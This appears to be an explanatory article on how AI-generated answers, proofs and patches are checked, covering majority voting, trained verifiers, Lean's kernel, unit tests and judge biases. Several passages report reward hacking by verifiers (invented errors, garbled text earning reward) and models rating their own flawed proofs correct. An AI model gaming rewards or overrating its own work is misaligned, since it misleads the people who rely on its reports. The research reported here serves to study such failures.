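# Checking AI answers by written reasoning, by running code and by formal proof

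## Choosing among candidate answers, and three ways to check them

A language model writes its answer piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from the likely continuations, so asking the same question ten times can produce ten different answers. Developers therefore often collect many answers to one problem and then choose one to return. Each collected answer is a *candidate*, which may be a number, a computer program or a proof. A *verifier* is any procedure that accepts, rejects or scores a candidate without knowing the true answer. This approach suits mathematics and programming better than most fields, because their answers are usually plainly right or wrong and a machine can do part of the checking.

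### Having a right answer and finding it

A large enough pool of candidate answers very often contains a right one. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) drew up to 10,000 answers per problem from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 128 mathematics problems from the MATH collection. *Coverage*, the share of problems with at least one right candidate, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000. But coverage assumes a judge who already knows which candidate is right. When practical methods chose the answer, the largest improvement in the share of problems answered correctly was from 40.50% to 41.41% over the same range.

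The two standard methods are *majority voting* and *best-of-N selection*. Majority voting returns the most common final answer in the pool. Best-of-N selection samples N candidates, has a verifier score each one, and returns the one with the highest score. Voting takes less compute because it needs no verifier, but it requires answers that can match, as when two correct solutions to an equation end in the same number. Two correct programs or proofs are seldom the same line for line.

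Bay and Yearick (2026), in *When More Sampling Hurts*, explain why voting stalls. As samples accumulate, the vote settles on the model's most likely answer, right or wrong. Suppose a model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, with the rest of its answers scattered. Twenty samples will include the right answer with probability 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99%, but the wrong answer becomes more likely to win the vote as samples are added. Bay and Yearick measured this effect using a public log of 256 attempts by a very small Llama model at each of 500 MATH problems. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, reached 88%. The vote's accuracy levelled off at 45% after about 64 samples, still well above the roughly 27% for a single sample. More than half of the vote's successes came from problems that the model got right less than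 half the time, because the wrong answers were scattered enough for the right one to be the most common.

Those models are old or small, and the gap is narrower with better ones. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?*, took 16 responses from each of three open reasoning models (models that write out long working before they answer) on 150 contest questions from 2025 and 2026. The majority vote was right in 78.4% of cases, and the pool contained a right answer in 87.7%. The gap surely narrowed partly because the pool was smaller, and the way reasoning models fail may also have contributed. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) compares models with and without a reasoning chain. It reports that wrong answers cluster more tightly with reasoning, which hurts voting, but that the set of problems where this matters shrinks by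 a factor of 2.7 because the model is wrong less often.

When the vote was wrong in Ma and Zhang's experiment, the right answer was among the candidates only 43% of the time. In the other 57% of these cases, no verifier could have selected it. *LLM-as-an-Improver* (2026) describes verification as determining which solution is returned from those that generation makes available.

Frontier models can also benefit from selection among several attempts. In *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, Kwok, Li and colleagues (2026) sampled five attempts from GPT-5.5 at each task in Terminal-Bench V2, a set of long jobs in a computer's command shell. A single attempt succeeded 83.1% of the time. Picking a successful attempt whenever there was one would have raised the rate to 92.1%. Using an older model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the verifier raised it to 86.5%, a bit over a third of the available gain. A stronger verifier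 might have recovered more, but this result doesn't show whether it would.

### Three kinds of check

A *reasoning-based verifier* takes the problem and the candidate answer as text and produces a written analysis that ends in a verdict or a score. An *execution-based check* runs code on some inputs and returns a pass or a fail. In a *formal check*, a program called a proof assistant takes a mathematical statement and a proof, both written in a language with exact rules, and accepts or rejects the proof.

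*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of checking by written reasoning. A man cancels a $60 cable package and buys Netflix for $10 a month plus two other services that cost $10 *each*, with 20% off for bundling the two. The candidate answer used $10 as the price of both services together, so it priced the bundle at $8 and concluded that he saves $42 instead of $34. A conventional verifier, which outputs only a score, gave this answer 0.999 out of 1. The researchers' own verifier went through the solution step by step, calculated that the bundle costs $16, and ended with "No"; its score, an average over many such analyses, was 0.0015. The researchers picked this case to show their method at its best, so it illustrates how the method works but doesn't indicate how often it succeeds.

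In an execution-based check, the code may be the candidate itself or a separate program written to check an answer. Ma and Zhang tried separate programs on their contest questions. They had the model write eight programs for each question and replaced the majority vote whenever at least six of the outputs agreed on a different answer. This corrected 2.59 wrong votes per 100 cases and overturned no correct ones. Eight more rounds of written reasoning by the same model, under the same rule, hardly ever changed the vote. Ma and Zhang caution that a program can run to the end without solving the problem, and that their comparison does not isolate execution as the cause of the gain.

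A trustworthy automatic check largely removes the difficulty of choosing among candidate answers. Brown and colleagues sampled 250 attempts at each of a set of real software bugs (SWE-bench Lite) and raised the share of bugs fixed from 15.9% to 56%. They selected fixes using the projects' own test suites, which the benchmark also uses for grading, so a developer who has to write the tests first is in a weaker position.

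### Counting a verifier's mistakes

A verifier can go wrong in two ways. A *false acceptance* is a wrong candidate that the verifier passes, and a *false rejection* is a right candidate that it fails. Software testers have long known the same pair as the miss and the false alarm, the names in *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*. Take an invented pool of 100 candidates, 20 of them right:

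| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right candidates | 18 | 2 (false rejections) | 20 |
| Wrong candidates | 12 (false acceptances) | 68 | 80 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The false rejection rate is 2 out of the 20 right candidates, or 10%. The false acceptance rate is 12 out of the 80 wrong ones, or 15%. To judge how far to trust an accepted answer, a user also needs the share of accepted candidates that are wrong, which here is 12 out of 30, or 40%. That share would change with the number of right candidates in the pool, even if both rates stayed the same.

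The two mistakes also differ in how much harm they do. Here the two false rejections do no harm, because 18 right candidates survive. On a hard problem where only one of the hundred candidates is right, rejecting it leaves the selector with no right answer to return. A false acceptance is dangerous at any difficulty, because the selector may return that wrong candidate.

### Specifications, tests and oracles

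Judging whether a program is correct requires a *specification*, which describes the inputs the program must handle and what it should do with each. For a contest problem this is the problem text, while for most working software it is a mixture of documentation and what the developers had in mind.

A *unit test* checks one small piece of a program against the specification for one input. It pairs that input with a *test oracle*, which states what the output should be. Suppose the specification is to return the median of a list of numbers, taking the average of the two middle values when the list has even length. One test might have the input 3, 1, 2 and the expected output 2. A program that sorts the list and returns a single middle item passes this test, although it is wrong for every even-length list whose two middle values differ. A second test, with input 1, 2, 3, 4 and expected output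 2.5, catches the error. If the expected output in the second test were mistakenly written as 3, the test would fail every correct program and might well pass the faulty one.

Inventing test inputs is easier than stating the correct outputs. Barr, Harman and colleagues, in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, describe the difficulty of telling correct from incorrect behaviour for a given input as a bottleneck for automated testing. According to the survey *Large Language Models for Unit Testing* (2025), this is hard for language models because the oracle, the part of a test that decides whether the output is correct, has to capture what the designer intended, but the code shows only what somebody implemented. In *Nexus* (2025), researchers had a small model, GPT-4.1-nano, write tests from plain-language descriptions, then traced every faulty test to its cause by hand. On HumanEval, a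 set of short programming exercises, 88.89% of the faults were in the expected output and 11.11% in the input. On the other benchmarks with complete figures, about 80% to 91% of the faults were in the expected output. Larger models presumably make fewer such errors, but the imbalance makes sense because stating the right output in effect requires solving the problem for that input.

People also write faulty tests. Brown and colleagues ran the test suites of CodeContests, a collection of competitive programming problems, on solutions that the collection lists as correct. For 35 of the 122 problems they could check, some of these solutions failed. Some problems allow several valid outputs, but their tests accept only one. Other tests use inputs that the problem statement rules out, such as zero where it specifies a positive number. In SWE-bench Lite, 11.3% of the problems had tests that could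 pass a program on one run and fail it on another.

*Chapter 4* of SWEBOK, a reference guide to software engineering, defines testing as running a program on a finite set of cases from a domain that is usually infinite. Even with flawless oracles, then, a test suite can miss errors on inputs it doesn't try. For example, the formula n² + n + 41 gives a prime number for every whole number n from 0 to 39, so the claim that it always gives a prime would pass a test of those forty values. The claim is false, because at n = 40 the formula gives 1,681, which is 41 × 41.

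### Proof assistants and the kernel

A proof covers every case of the statement it proves, including all the ones nobody thought to try. A proof assistant is software in which people (or models) write such statements and proofs so that a machine can check each step. The one that matters most here is Lean, which is also a programming language. A very small Lean theorem looks like this:

```lean
theorem add_swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := Nat.add_comm a b
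```

The part between the second colon and the `:=` is the formal statement: for any natural numbers a and b, a + b equals b + a. The proof comes after the `:=` and is here a reference to a fact already in Lean's library. Lean treats a statement as a type, roughly as "whole number" is a type of data, and a proof as an object of that type, which users call a *proof term*. Lean can then check a proof mechanically. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, the checker works out the type of the proof term and tests whether it matches the claimed statement, up to computation. If they do not match, Lean rejects the proof.

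The program that does this is the *kernel*, which its designers keep small on purpose. Instead of writing long proofs as raw proof terms, users call tactics, which are commands that search for a proof or fill in routine steps. Tactics can be complicated and full of bugs, but this doesn't endanger the result, because each tactic has to produce a proof term and the kernel checks that term regardless of where it came from. Rocq, another proof assistant, has the same design. This is useful for checking candidates from a language model, because the model can guess or copy a proof and the kernel will still check it in the same way. A sound kernel would reject any attempted proof of the false claim that n² + n + 41 is always prime.

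Lean's acceptance of a proof still rests on assumptions. In Lean, `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. The editor shows tick marks beside a theorem even when an earlier result it relies on contains a `sorry`, so a careful user also runs a command that lists every axiom the proof depends on. Three standard axioms are harmless, and any other needs an explanation. In the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof*, Lean's developers put unreviewed AI-generated proofs in the same class as deliberate attempts to mislead, and for high-risk cases they recommend a tool called comparator. The user writes the theorem statement in a trusted file. Comparator then builds the untrusted proof in an isolated environment, replays it through the kernel, and confirms that it proves the theorem in the trusted file. The user must still trust Lean's logic, the kernel's code, comparator and its isolation,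 and the statement in the trusted file.

A kernel can check that a proof is valid, but not that the formal statement means the same thing as the English problem. A statement that differs slightly from the problem (a failure of *faithfulness*) can still have a valid proof. Similarly, running a unit test doesn't check whether its expected output is correct, and no machine checks any part of a written analysis. When developers check thousands of answers, a language model often writes the formal statements, expected outputs and analyses, and sometimes it is the same model that produced the candidates. Its errors can enter the check through any of these.

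## Verification by written reasoning

Since no machine checks a written analysis, a reasoning-based verifier's verdict is only as reliable as the model's reading. Most research since 2024 has aimed to make models read more carefully, either by training them to judge or by making them set out their evidence in a fixed form.

### From an analysis to a score

Before then, researchers usually verified answers with a language model they had retrained as a classifier, which gave a score without writing anything. The generative verifier of Zhang and colleagues, which caught the mispriced streaming bundle, can still write, and its score comes from the probabilities of the model's next words.

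The model first receives the problem, the candidate solution and an instruction to verify step by step, and writes an analysis. The prompt then asks whether the answer is correct, yes or no. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word, and the probability it gives to "Yes" at this point is the score. Because any one analysis can contain mistakes of its own, the researchers sample K analyses and take the average:

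score(x, y) = (1/K) × [ p(Yes | x, y, v₁) + p(Yes | x, y, v₂) + … + p(Yes | x, y, v_K) ]

Here x is the problem, y is the candidate solution, and v₁ to v_K are the analyses. Zhang and colleagues used K = 32. They call the procedure majority voting, but it averages probabilities, so a low-confidence "No" lowers the score less than a high-confidence one.

One of the paper's examples shows why a single analysis isn't enough. A candidate solution simplified −1 + 3(x − 8)/2 to 3x/2 − 23/2, when the constant should be −13. The printed analysis found the mistake and ended in "No", but the average score over all 32 analyses was 0.438, so many of the others must have leaned towards "Yes". That score is an uncertain verdict on its own, but it may be good enough for best-of-N selection, where a wrong candidate only has to score lower than a right one. The older kind of classifier gave the same solution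 0.827.

The verifiers were small open models from Google's Gemma family, which Zhang and colleagues trained on correct and incorrect solutions, each paired with an analysis. For GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, a larger model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, wrote the training analyses. It had a reference solution to work from, which makes errors easier to point out, and the researchers kept only the analyses that reached the right verdict. Filtering by verdict alone would have let through many poor analyses, because a guess is right half the time.

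| Task | Before selection | Best-of-N with the generative verifier |
|---|---|---|
| String manipulation (sorting words, joining last letters) | 5% | 45.3% |
| GSM8K | 73% | 93.4% |
| MATH | 28% | 44.6% |
| Abstract algebra questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test | 37.9% | 53.5% |

On the string tasks, the verifier did nearly as well as a perfect judge, so most of the remaining failures were problems where no candidate was right. A program generated the training analyses for these tasks without errors, which is possible for few tasks. On MATH, the verifier matched the classifier's best-of-32 result with about five candidates, 6.4 times fewer, even though it had trained only on much easier grade-school problems.

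The generative verifier's gains are smaller when measured against the classifier than against no selection at all. It reached 53.5% on abstract algebra, compared with 50% for the classifier, and 91.1% on elementary mathematics, compared with 90.6%. When Zhang and colleagues had it answer "Yes" or "No" without writing an analysis first, it did about as well as the classifier or slightly better, so most of its advantage came from writing the analysis.

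These results are from 2024 and used models that are now far behind. Gemini 1.0 Pro, with no training as a verifier, judged answers less well than the small trained verifiers, and Zhang and colleagues concluded that verifiers need training. Several of the newer methods described below get useful verdicts from stronger models without special training. Within about a year, models trained by rewarding correct final answers went from poor to near-perfect results on contests such as AIME, an American school competition, so a method for picking the right number on a word problem is now of little use by itself. Researchers have moved on to candidates with no single number to compare, mainly full proofs and changes to large codebases.

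### Verifiers trained on whole proofs

A proof can reach a true conclusion by a bad argument, so you can learn little about whether a proof is right by checking only its conclusion. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) reports that models trained on final answers often accept proofs with obvious logical flaws (false acceptances).

Their own verifier reads a problem and a proof, lists the issues it finds, and gives a score of 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for a sound one with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for one with a fatal flaw. Human experts scored a set of proofs in the same way. During training, the verifier received a reward of 1 − |s′ − s|, where s′ is its score and s is the expert's, provided its answer followed the required format.

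The verifier can still earn this reward by giving a flawed proof the right low score and justifying it with an error that doesn't exist. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues added a *meta-verifier*, a second model that reads the analysis and judges whether the issues are real and whether they justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's mark. The average quality of the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of the scores stayed the same. The meta-verifier itself marked the quality, so the size of the improvement is somewhat uncertain. An invented error behind a correct score does no harm when the score is used only to select proofs, but it matters when someone uses the analysis to repair the proof.

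Shao and colleagues used the analyses to repair proofs. For the hardest problems, they had one model write 64 proofs and 64 analyses of each, or 4,096 analyses before any rewriting. In each round, the model rewrote the highest-scoring proofs to address the issues found. The search stopped when a proof passed all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds. Human experts graded the best proofs and found that the system had solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest where the best human score was 90. These results come from writing, checking and rewriting together, so they don't measure the verifier alone. More relevant to the verifier, the fully solved problems had proofs that passed all 64 checks, while on the others the model typically found real faults in its own work.

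*ProofVerifier* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly measured how often models judge proofs correctly. Human annotators, two per proof, labelled 141 of the 238 test proofs right and 97 wrong, so a verifier that accepted every proof would score 59%. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini both scored a little under 75%. The paper's largest verifier, with 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), scored 72.5% before training and 82.4% after it, with about 42 verdicts still wrong.

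The gain partly carries over to proofs from other sources. On another human-labelled collection, the smallest trained verifier improved from 70.8% to 75.7%, but OpenAI's older o3 reached 83.1% without this training. A verifier trained on one group's proofs may learn features specific to those proofs.

Yang and colleagues also describe how training can make the tendency to accept worse. At the start of training, their verifiers tended to accept a proof rather than look for the decisive error. Acceptances are shorter than rejections, which have to locate a flaw and explain it. A common training method gives short rewarded answers an outsized influence on the model, so it strengthened this tendency. The researchers had to change how the method weighted long and short answers. They also added a second model that withheld the reward from garbled analyses, because a page of repetition could otherwise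 earn the full reward by ending with the right verdict.

Work of this kind continues, and *LeanPRM* draws on the proof assistant Lean to supervise a verifier of ordinary-language proofs (*LeanPRM* (2026)).

### Checking a proof one module at a time

In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) change the form of the proof to get a more careful reading from ordinary models without further training. They start from other researchers' finding that Gemini Deep Think, which reached gold-medal level at the 2025 Olympiad, graded Olympiad proofs with only 50% accuracy.

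Part of the difficulty is that a long proof in English scatters its assumptions. A condition from page one may matter on page six, and the reader has to carry it along. A formal proof avoids this by stating the premises and conclusion of every lemma, so that a checker can look at each lemma by itself. *Pseudo-Formalization* copies that structure and keeps the English. The checking procedure built on it, *Block Verification*, goes as follows:

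1. A model rewrites the proof as a set of modules. Each has its premises, its conclusion and the argument that leads from one to the other. The rewrite also records which modules rely on which, and no circle is allowed. The model has to preserve the original argument, mistakes included, and a further check compares the rewrite with the original and sends back anything that differs.
2. For each module, a separate call to the model asks whether the argument establishes the conclusion. The model sees the premises that apply and the statements of the modules this one relies on, and it takes those statements as proved.
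3. Another call, the *calibrator*, reads all the error reports. It throws out typos, harmless ambiguities and faults that the rewriting introduced, according to how strict the user wants to be, and gives a verdict on the original proof.
4. The whole procedure runs k times, and the proof passes only if every run accepts it.

A candidate proof for an Olympiad problem illustrates the second step. An early part of the proof showed that a certain set cannot contain both a number d and its negative −d. A later lemma treated this as if it meant that all the nonzero members of the set had the same sign. That doesn't follow, because the set {1, −2} doesn't contain the negative of either member, yet its members have different signs. The two passages are far apart in the full proof, but the rewritten version places the earlier result next to the argument that misuses it, and the verifier flagged the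 faulty inference.

Barkallah and colleagues also prove a limit on how much text each check must handle. If every module's parts are at most L characters long and the modules are nested at most D levels deep, each check needs to handle at most a constant times L(L + D + 1) characters, however many modules the proof has. The theorem doesn't establish that the model judges short passages well. For that, the researchers rely on the observation that language models do worse as their input gets longer. The theorem also assumes that somebody has already produced a good set of modules.

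They call a proof or step "positive" when it contains an error. Their *recall* is the share of real errors that the verifier finds, so for whole proofs it equals 100% minus the false acceptance rate. *Precision* is the share of reported errors that are real, and each false rejection lowers it. In the invented pool of 100 candidates from the previous section, the verifier rejected 68 of the 80 wrong candidates and 2 of the 20 right ones, so recall would be 68/80, or 85%, and precision 68/70, or 97%.

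If a single objection in k runs is enough to reject a proof, more runs can only reduce false acceptances and increase false rejections. Suppose each run overlooks a certain flaw 30% of the time and wrongly objects to a correct proof 5% of the time. If the runs were independent, eight of them would let the flawed proof through less than once in 10,000 attempts and would reject the correct proof about 34% of the time. In practice, the flawed proof would get through much more often, because a model that overlooks a flaw once is likely to overlook it again.

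#### Competition proofs

*Hard2Verify* is a benchmark of 200 proofs that leading models wrote for 80 Olympiad and Putnam problems. Annotators marked each of its 1,860 steps as right or wrong. Barkallah and colleagues used it to compare their method, Block Verification, with a plain judge, which reads the whole proof in one call and marks every step. Both methods used GPT-5.4 mini. After eight runs, both had found around 90% of the wrong steps, but Block Verification wrongly flagged 28% fewer correct steps per proof.

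Someone choosing between proofs cares more about the verdict on the whole proof, where the results are more mixed. Block Verification accepted far fewer flawed proofs than the plain judge, but its precision was not better at every setting. A user who must avoid rejecting correct proofs might still prefer the plain judge at some settings.

The researchers also removed parts of the method one by one to find out which of them matter:

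- Without the check that the rewrite is faithful to the original, the results got slightly worse and the cost fell by about a quarter.
- Without module-by-module checking, so that one call judged the entire rewritten proof, the results were worse than with the full method but still better than the plain judge's. Rewriting the proof clearly helps by itself.
- Without the calibrator's judgment, so that every objection counted, the results fell below those of the plain judge.
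- With a separate call for each original step and no rewriting, the verifier raised few false alarms and missed many errors. It needed six runs, or about 56 calls per proof, to find as many errors as the plain judge found in one call.

A model checking one small module will nearly always find something to object to, so a later step has to sort the serious objections from the rest. The number of calls doesn't explain the gain, because the step-by-step version made about as many per run (9.3 steps per proof compared with 9.9 modules) and did much worse.

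#### Research papers and the First Proof problems

For research mathematics, Barkallah and colleagues collected 100 preprints from arXiv whose authors had later admitted an error in a particular lemma or theorem. The set contains 109 such errors. The verifier received each paper as it stood before the correction and had to name the faulty result.

After eight runs, both methods still missed roughly 40% of the known errors. Block Verification found more of them than the plain judge and raised fewer objections that matched no known error, though both methods raised several of these per paper. Some may be real mistakes that the authors never noticed or mentioned, in which case the benchmark understates precision. The benchmark can also overstate a verifier's performance, because it gives credit for naming the right lemma even if the reason is wrong. Block Verification's advantage held for three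 sizes of GPT-5.4 on a subset of 35 papers, which suggests that the rewriting will remain useful as models get stronger, at least for a while.

The third benchmark requires the right reason as well. It comes from First Proof, where mathematicians contribute questions from their own research that no leading model could solve when the project released them. In its second round, four AI systems attempted the questions, and two or three mathematicians refereed each attempt. Barkallah and colleagues dropped one system's attempts, each of which contained many errors, and kept the others on which the referees agreed. That left 13 flawed proofs and 3 correct ones, with 24 errors in total.

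A single run of Block Verification, using GPT-5.5 with web search, found 66% of these 24 errors, and 77% of its objections were real. The plain judge found 54%, about three fewer errors, and 76% of its objections were real. The set has only three correct proofs, too few to say much about false rejections, and dropping the proofs on which the referees disagreed probably removed the hardest cases. GPT-5.5 also matched the objections to the referees' errors, so the scoring depends partly on a model's judgment.

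Repeated runs raised the share of errors that Block Verification found from 66% to 71%, but hardly changed the plain judge's share. The plain judge seems to have found the same errors each time, as one would expect if it misses errors mainly because of gaps in the model's understanding rather than by chance.

### Reading code without running it

Program code invites a different kind of careless reading, in which the verifier guesses what a function does from its name. Ugare and Chandra (2026), in *Agentic Code Reasoning*, give an example from Django, a widely used web framework written in Python. Two *patches* (proposed changes to the source code) were meant to print a year as two digits, including years before 1000:

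```python
return format(self.data.year, "04d")[-2:]     # patch 1
return '%02d' % (self.data.year % 100)        # patch 2
```

Both patches appear to give "76" for the year 476, and a model reasoning freely judged them equivalent. But Patch 1 crashes because it passes a number to `format`, which the file redefines to take a date. A second verifier, which had to trace each function to its definition, found the file's own `format` and correctly concluded that the patches are not equivalent.

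That second verifier used what Ugare and Chandra call *semi-formal reasoning*, in which the model fills in a template given in the prompt. The model first states what each patch changes and what the tests check. For each test, it then traces the path through the code and claims that the test will pass or fail with each patch. If the patches differ, it must name a test that passes with one and fails with the other. Its conclusion must follow from these entries. The whole answer is in ordinary language, and no program checks it.

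The main experiment used 200 patches that an AI agent had written for real bugs, half of them right and half wrong. The verifier had to decide whether each patch would give the same test results as the known correct one, and the researchers compared its verdicts with actual test runs. They tried two Anthropic models in four modes:

| Mode | Sonnet 4.5 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One call with the problem and both patches | 80.0% | 86.0% |
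| One call with the full text of the changed files added | 82.0% | 87.5% |
| An agent that explores the repository and reasons freely | 84.5% | 87.0% |
| An agent that explores the repository and fills in the template | 91.5% | 93.0% |

A baseline program that only measures how similar the two texts are reached 73%, with its cut-off tuned on the same patches. Letting Opus explore the repository did not help by itself, and Opus did slightly worse that way than in a single call with the relevant files attached. Only the template brought a real improvement. With it, Opus got 12 more patches in 200 right than with free exploration, but took roughly twice as many steps.

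On a harder set of 170 pairs, chosen because the patches were difficult to tell apart, the template raised overall accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8%. It mainly reduced how often the agent called equivalent patches different. Accuracy rose from 78.0% to 93.0% on pairs that behaved the same, but only from 78.6% to 82.9% on pairs that behaved differently. The agent still called about one in six of the differing pairs equivalent, which is a false acceptance if one patch in the pair is known to be right.

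Ugare and Chandra found three main causes of the errors that Opus still made on the 200 patches when it used the template. Sometimes the agent assumed what a function does without tracing it, even though the template told it to trace. Sometimes the code belonged to an outside library whose source wasn't available, and the agent guessed what a function does from its name. Sometimes the agent noticed a real difference between the patches but wrongly concluded that it wouldn't affect any test.

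The 93% was also measured on an easier task than the one a selector faces. The verifier could read the correct patch and the source code of the tests, neither of which exists for a bug that nobody has fixed yet. The agent couldn't run the project or its tests, but it could run small separate scripts to check how Python behaves. The template doesn't always help, either. When the task was to locate the faulty lines behind a failing test, it raised Opus's score on 90 bugs from 43.3% to 47.8%, while Sonnet's went from 31.1% to 30.0%. A bug counted as found if five guesses covered every faulty region.

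### Labels, tone and length

The methods so far try to focus the verifier on a candidate's content. In *Bias in the Loop*, Zhao, Esmaeili and Fard (2026) tested how easily other cues can sway it. They used CodeJudgeBench, a set of 5,352 pairs in which one answer is right and the other wrong, and asked a model to pick the better answer. Then they left the code alone but attached a short note to the first answer that a fair judge would ignore. One note described the answer as a refined revision, another as confident in tone, and another as long and detailed.

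These are the results for Qwen3-4B, a small open model, when it chose between two programs:

| Note on the first answer | Accuracy, right answer first | Accuracy, right answer second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 75.4% | 71.5% |
| "A refined revision" | 76.7% | 65.5% | 71.1% |
| Confident, constructive tone | 76.4% | 66.9% | 71.6% |
| Extended, highly detailed | 57.6% | 80.2% | 68.9% |

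The first two notes hardly changed the averages. They made the judge choose the first answer more often, whether it was right or wrong, so the gains when the right answer came first offset the losses when it came second. An experimenter who always put the right answer first would have reported that the "refined" label improves judgment by nine points. The note about length had the opposite effect and made the judge less likely to choose the answer it described.

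The results for a second model, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, were more extreme. With the note about a confident tone, it picked the right program 92.6% of the time when that program came first and 8.4% of the time when it came second, which means it chose the first answer almost every time. Without any note, its average over the two orders was under 53%, barely better than chance. A judge that can barely tell which program is right has no basis for overriding the label, so these results shouldn't be taken as typical of stronger models. Zhao and colleagues also report that Qwen3-4B, the general-purpose model, gave a verdict in the required form on only about 44% of the inputs, so its accuracies can only cover the cases it answered.

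The third judge, an unspecified GPT model, was much more accurate to begin with, but the notes still affected it. Without a note, it identified the correct one of two unit tests 77.5% of the time. Its accuracy fell to 62.5% when a note credited the right answer to AlphaCode2, a well-known coding system. When it chose between programs, the "refined" label raised its accuracy from 80.0% to 89.2%. To save money, the researchers only tested this model with the right answer first, so that rise could come from the same favouritism as in Qwen and isn't evidence of better judgment. Either shift still shows that text unrelated to correctness can change a capable judge's verdict.

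Some of this is easy to prevent. A developer can strip out labels and model names, run each comparison in both orders, and discard verdicts that flip. Scoring candidates one at a time, as Zhang and colleagues did, removes the order effect. A candidate's tone and length are harder to deal with because they come with the content. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work in which redundant code misled judges even though it left the program's behaviour unchanged. A coding agent's account of how well its work went would presumably have a similar effect on any verifier that reads it.

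### What a reader can judge

Despite these weaknesses, written reasoning can catch some errors that proof assistants and test suites don't check for, such as a mismatch between a candidate answer and what the problem asks. On the First Proof problems, Barkallah and colleagues first had a model read the original question and the theorem that the candidate claimed to prove, and decide only whether they matched.

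A written argument can also cover every run of a program. Ugare and Chandra asked a model whether two calls in a C++ project could ever behave differently. Reasoning freely, the model assumed that one of them handled invalid keys better. With the template, it traced where the keys came from, found that both places used the same fixed list of values, and concluded that an invalid key could never occur, which no number of passing tests would have established.

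The most important advantage of written reasoning may be that a verifier can start on a paper or a patch straight away. Running a project's tests requires first installing everything the project depends on and isolating it from the rest of the machine, and each project needs its own setup. Formalizing a piece of research mathematics can take experts months or years, partly because the formal libraries lack many of the definitions it needs.

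Written reasoning gives no outward sign when it has gone wrong. In another of Ugare and Chandra's questions, the agent filled in the template carefully and traced five functions, but missed later code that already handled the problem it had found. It gave a confident wrong answer, with more supporting detail than a careless reader would have produced. A user who takes thoroughness as a sign of correctness would trust that answer too much.

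The risk is greater when a model judges its own work. Shao and colleagues found that a model asked to write and assess a proof in the same response tends to call it correct, even when their separate verifier easily finds the flaws. They reduced the problem by training the model to assess itself honestly, using the separate verifier to grade its assessments. A developer who only prompts an existing model can't rely on such training. A fresh call given only the problem and the finished candidate removes the model's bias toward what it has just written, but the same gaps in knowledge remain, and the plain judge's flat results on First Proof suggest that asking again does little to fill them.

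## Verification by running code and model-written tests

A program's output doesn't depend on how convincing a solution sounds, so a short script, often written by a language model, can expose a mistake that another reading would miss.

### Checking a mathematical answer with a script

Suppose a problem asks how many three-digit numbers have digits that add up to 10. A standard counting formula gives 55, but it includes an impossible case in which the first digit is itself 10, so the right answer is 54. One line of Python tries all 900 numbers:

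```python
sum(1 for n in range(100, 1000) if sum(int(d) for d in str(n)) == 10)   # 54
```

A verifier that runs this line can reject every candidate that answers 55, however well it argues for the formula.

When an answer has to satisfy an equation, a script can check it by substituting it back. Suppose a candidate solution to √(x + 6) = x squares both sides and finds x = 3 and x = −2. Substitution confirms 3, since √9 = 3, and rules out the −2 that squaring introduced, since √4 is 2, not −2.

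Scripts like these mostly use standard Python tools. *AMTFV* (2026), a method for checking and correcting a model's mathematical answers, lets the model use SymPy for algebra, itertools for listing combinations, Fraction and Decimal for precise arithmetic, and Z3, a solver that searches for values meeting a set of conditions. Precision matters because ordinary computer arithmetic keeps only about 16 significant digits. The number e^(π√163) has 18 digits before the decimal point and differs from a whole number by less than a trillionth, so a script using ordinary arithmetic can't distinguish it from a whole number.

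An answer may have to meet several conditions. Depending on the problem, *BiVerify* (2026) checks whether the final answer satisfies the equations, lies in the allowed range, or fits conditions on counts and extreme values. One failed check is enough to reject the answer, and the system records which condition it broke. A language model still gives the verdict after reading the results, because *BiVerify* treats tool outputs as "evidence, not verdicts". This helps when a script crashes or tests the wrong condition, but it also brings back some of the weaknesses of written reasoning.

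A script settles a claim only if it covers every case, as it did with the 900 numbers. Many claims allow only a partial check:

| Claim | What a script can do | What this establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 54 three-digit numbers have digits adding up to 10 | Try all 900 | The whole claim |
| The only solution of an equation is 3 | Substitute 3 | That 3 is a solution, but not that it is the only one |
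| The largest value of a function is 7 | Evaluate it at the point given, then at many others | That the function reaches 7, but not that it never goes higher between the points tried |
| Every whole number has a certain property | Try the numbers up to some limit | That the claim is false, if one number fails; otherwise nothing beyond the limit |
| Every square leaves remainder 0 or 1 when divided by 4 | Try 0, 1, 2 and 3 | The whole claim, because the remainders repeat every four numbers |

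The script in the last row checks only four cases, so it needs an accompanying argument that these represent all the others. Without such an argument, even a very long search can mislead. George Pólya conjectured in 1919 that, up to any limit above 1, at least half of the whole numbers have an odd number of prime factors. The conjecture first fails at a limit of 906,150,257.

A search that can't prove a result can still help to choose between candidates. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026) compares its counting results with direct counts. The comparisons stop at size n = 8 because the number of arrangements grows from 40,320 at that size to about 479 million at n = 12. The paper describes them as confirming "a pattern, not a theorem", and it proves the theorem separately. But at one step the direct counts ruled out two of three possible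 rules, since one gave too few arrangements and another too many. The researchers also deliberately left out part of a formula, and the results then disagreed in exactly the cases where that part mattered. This kind of test is useful because a check that accepts every answer is worthless but can look the same as one that works.

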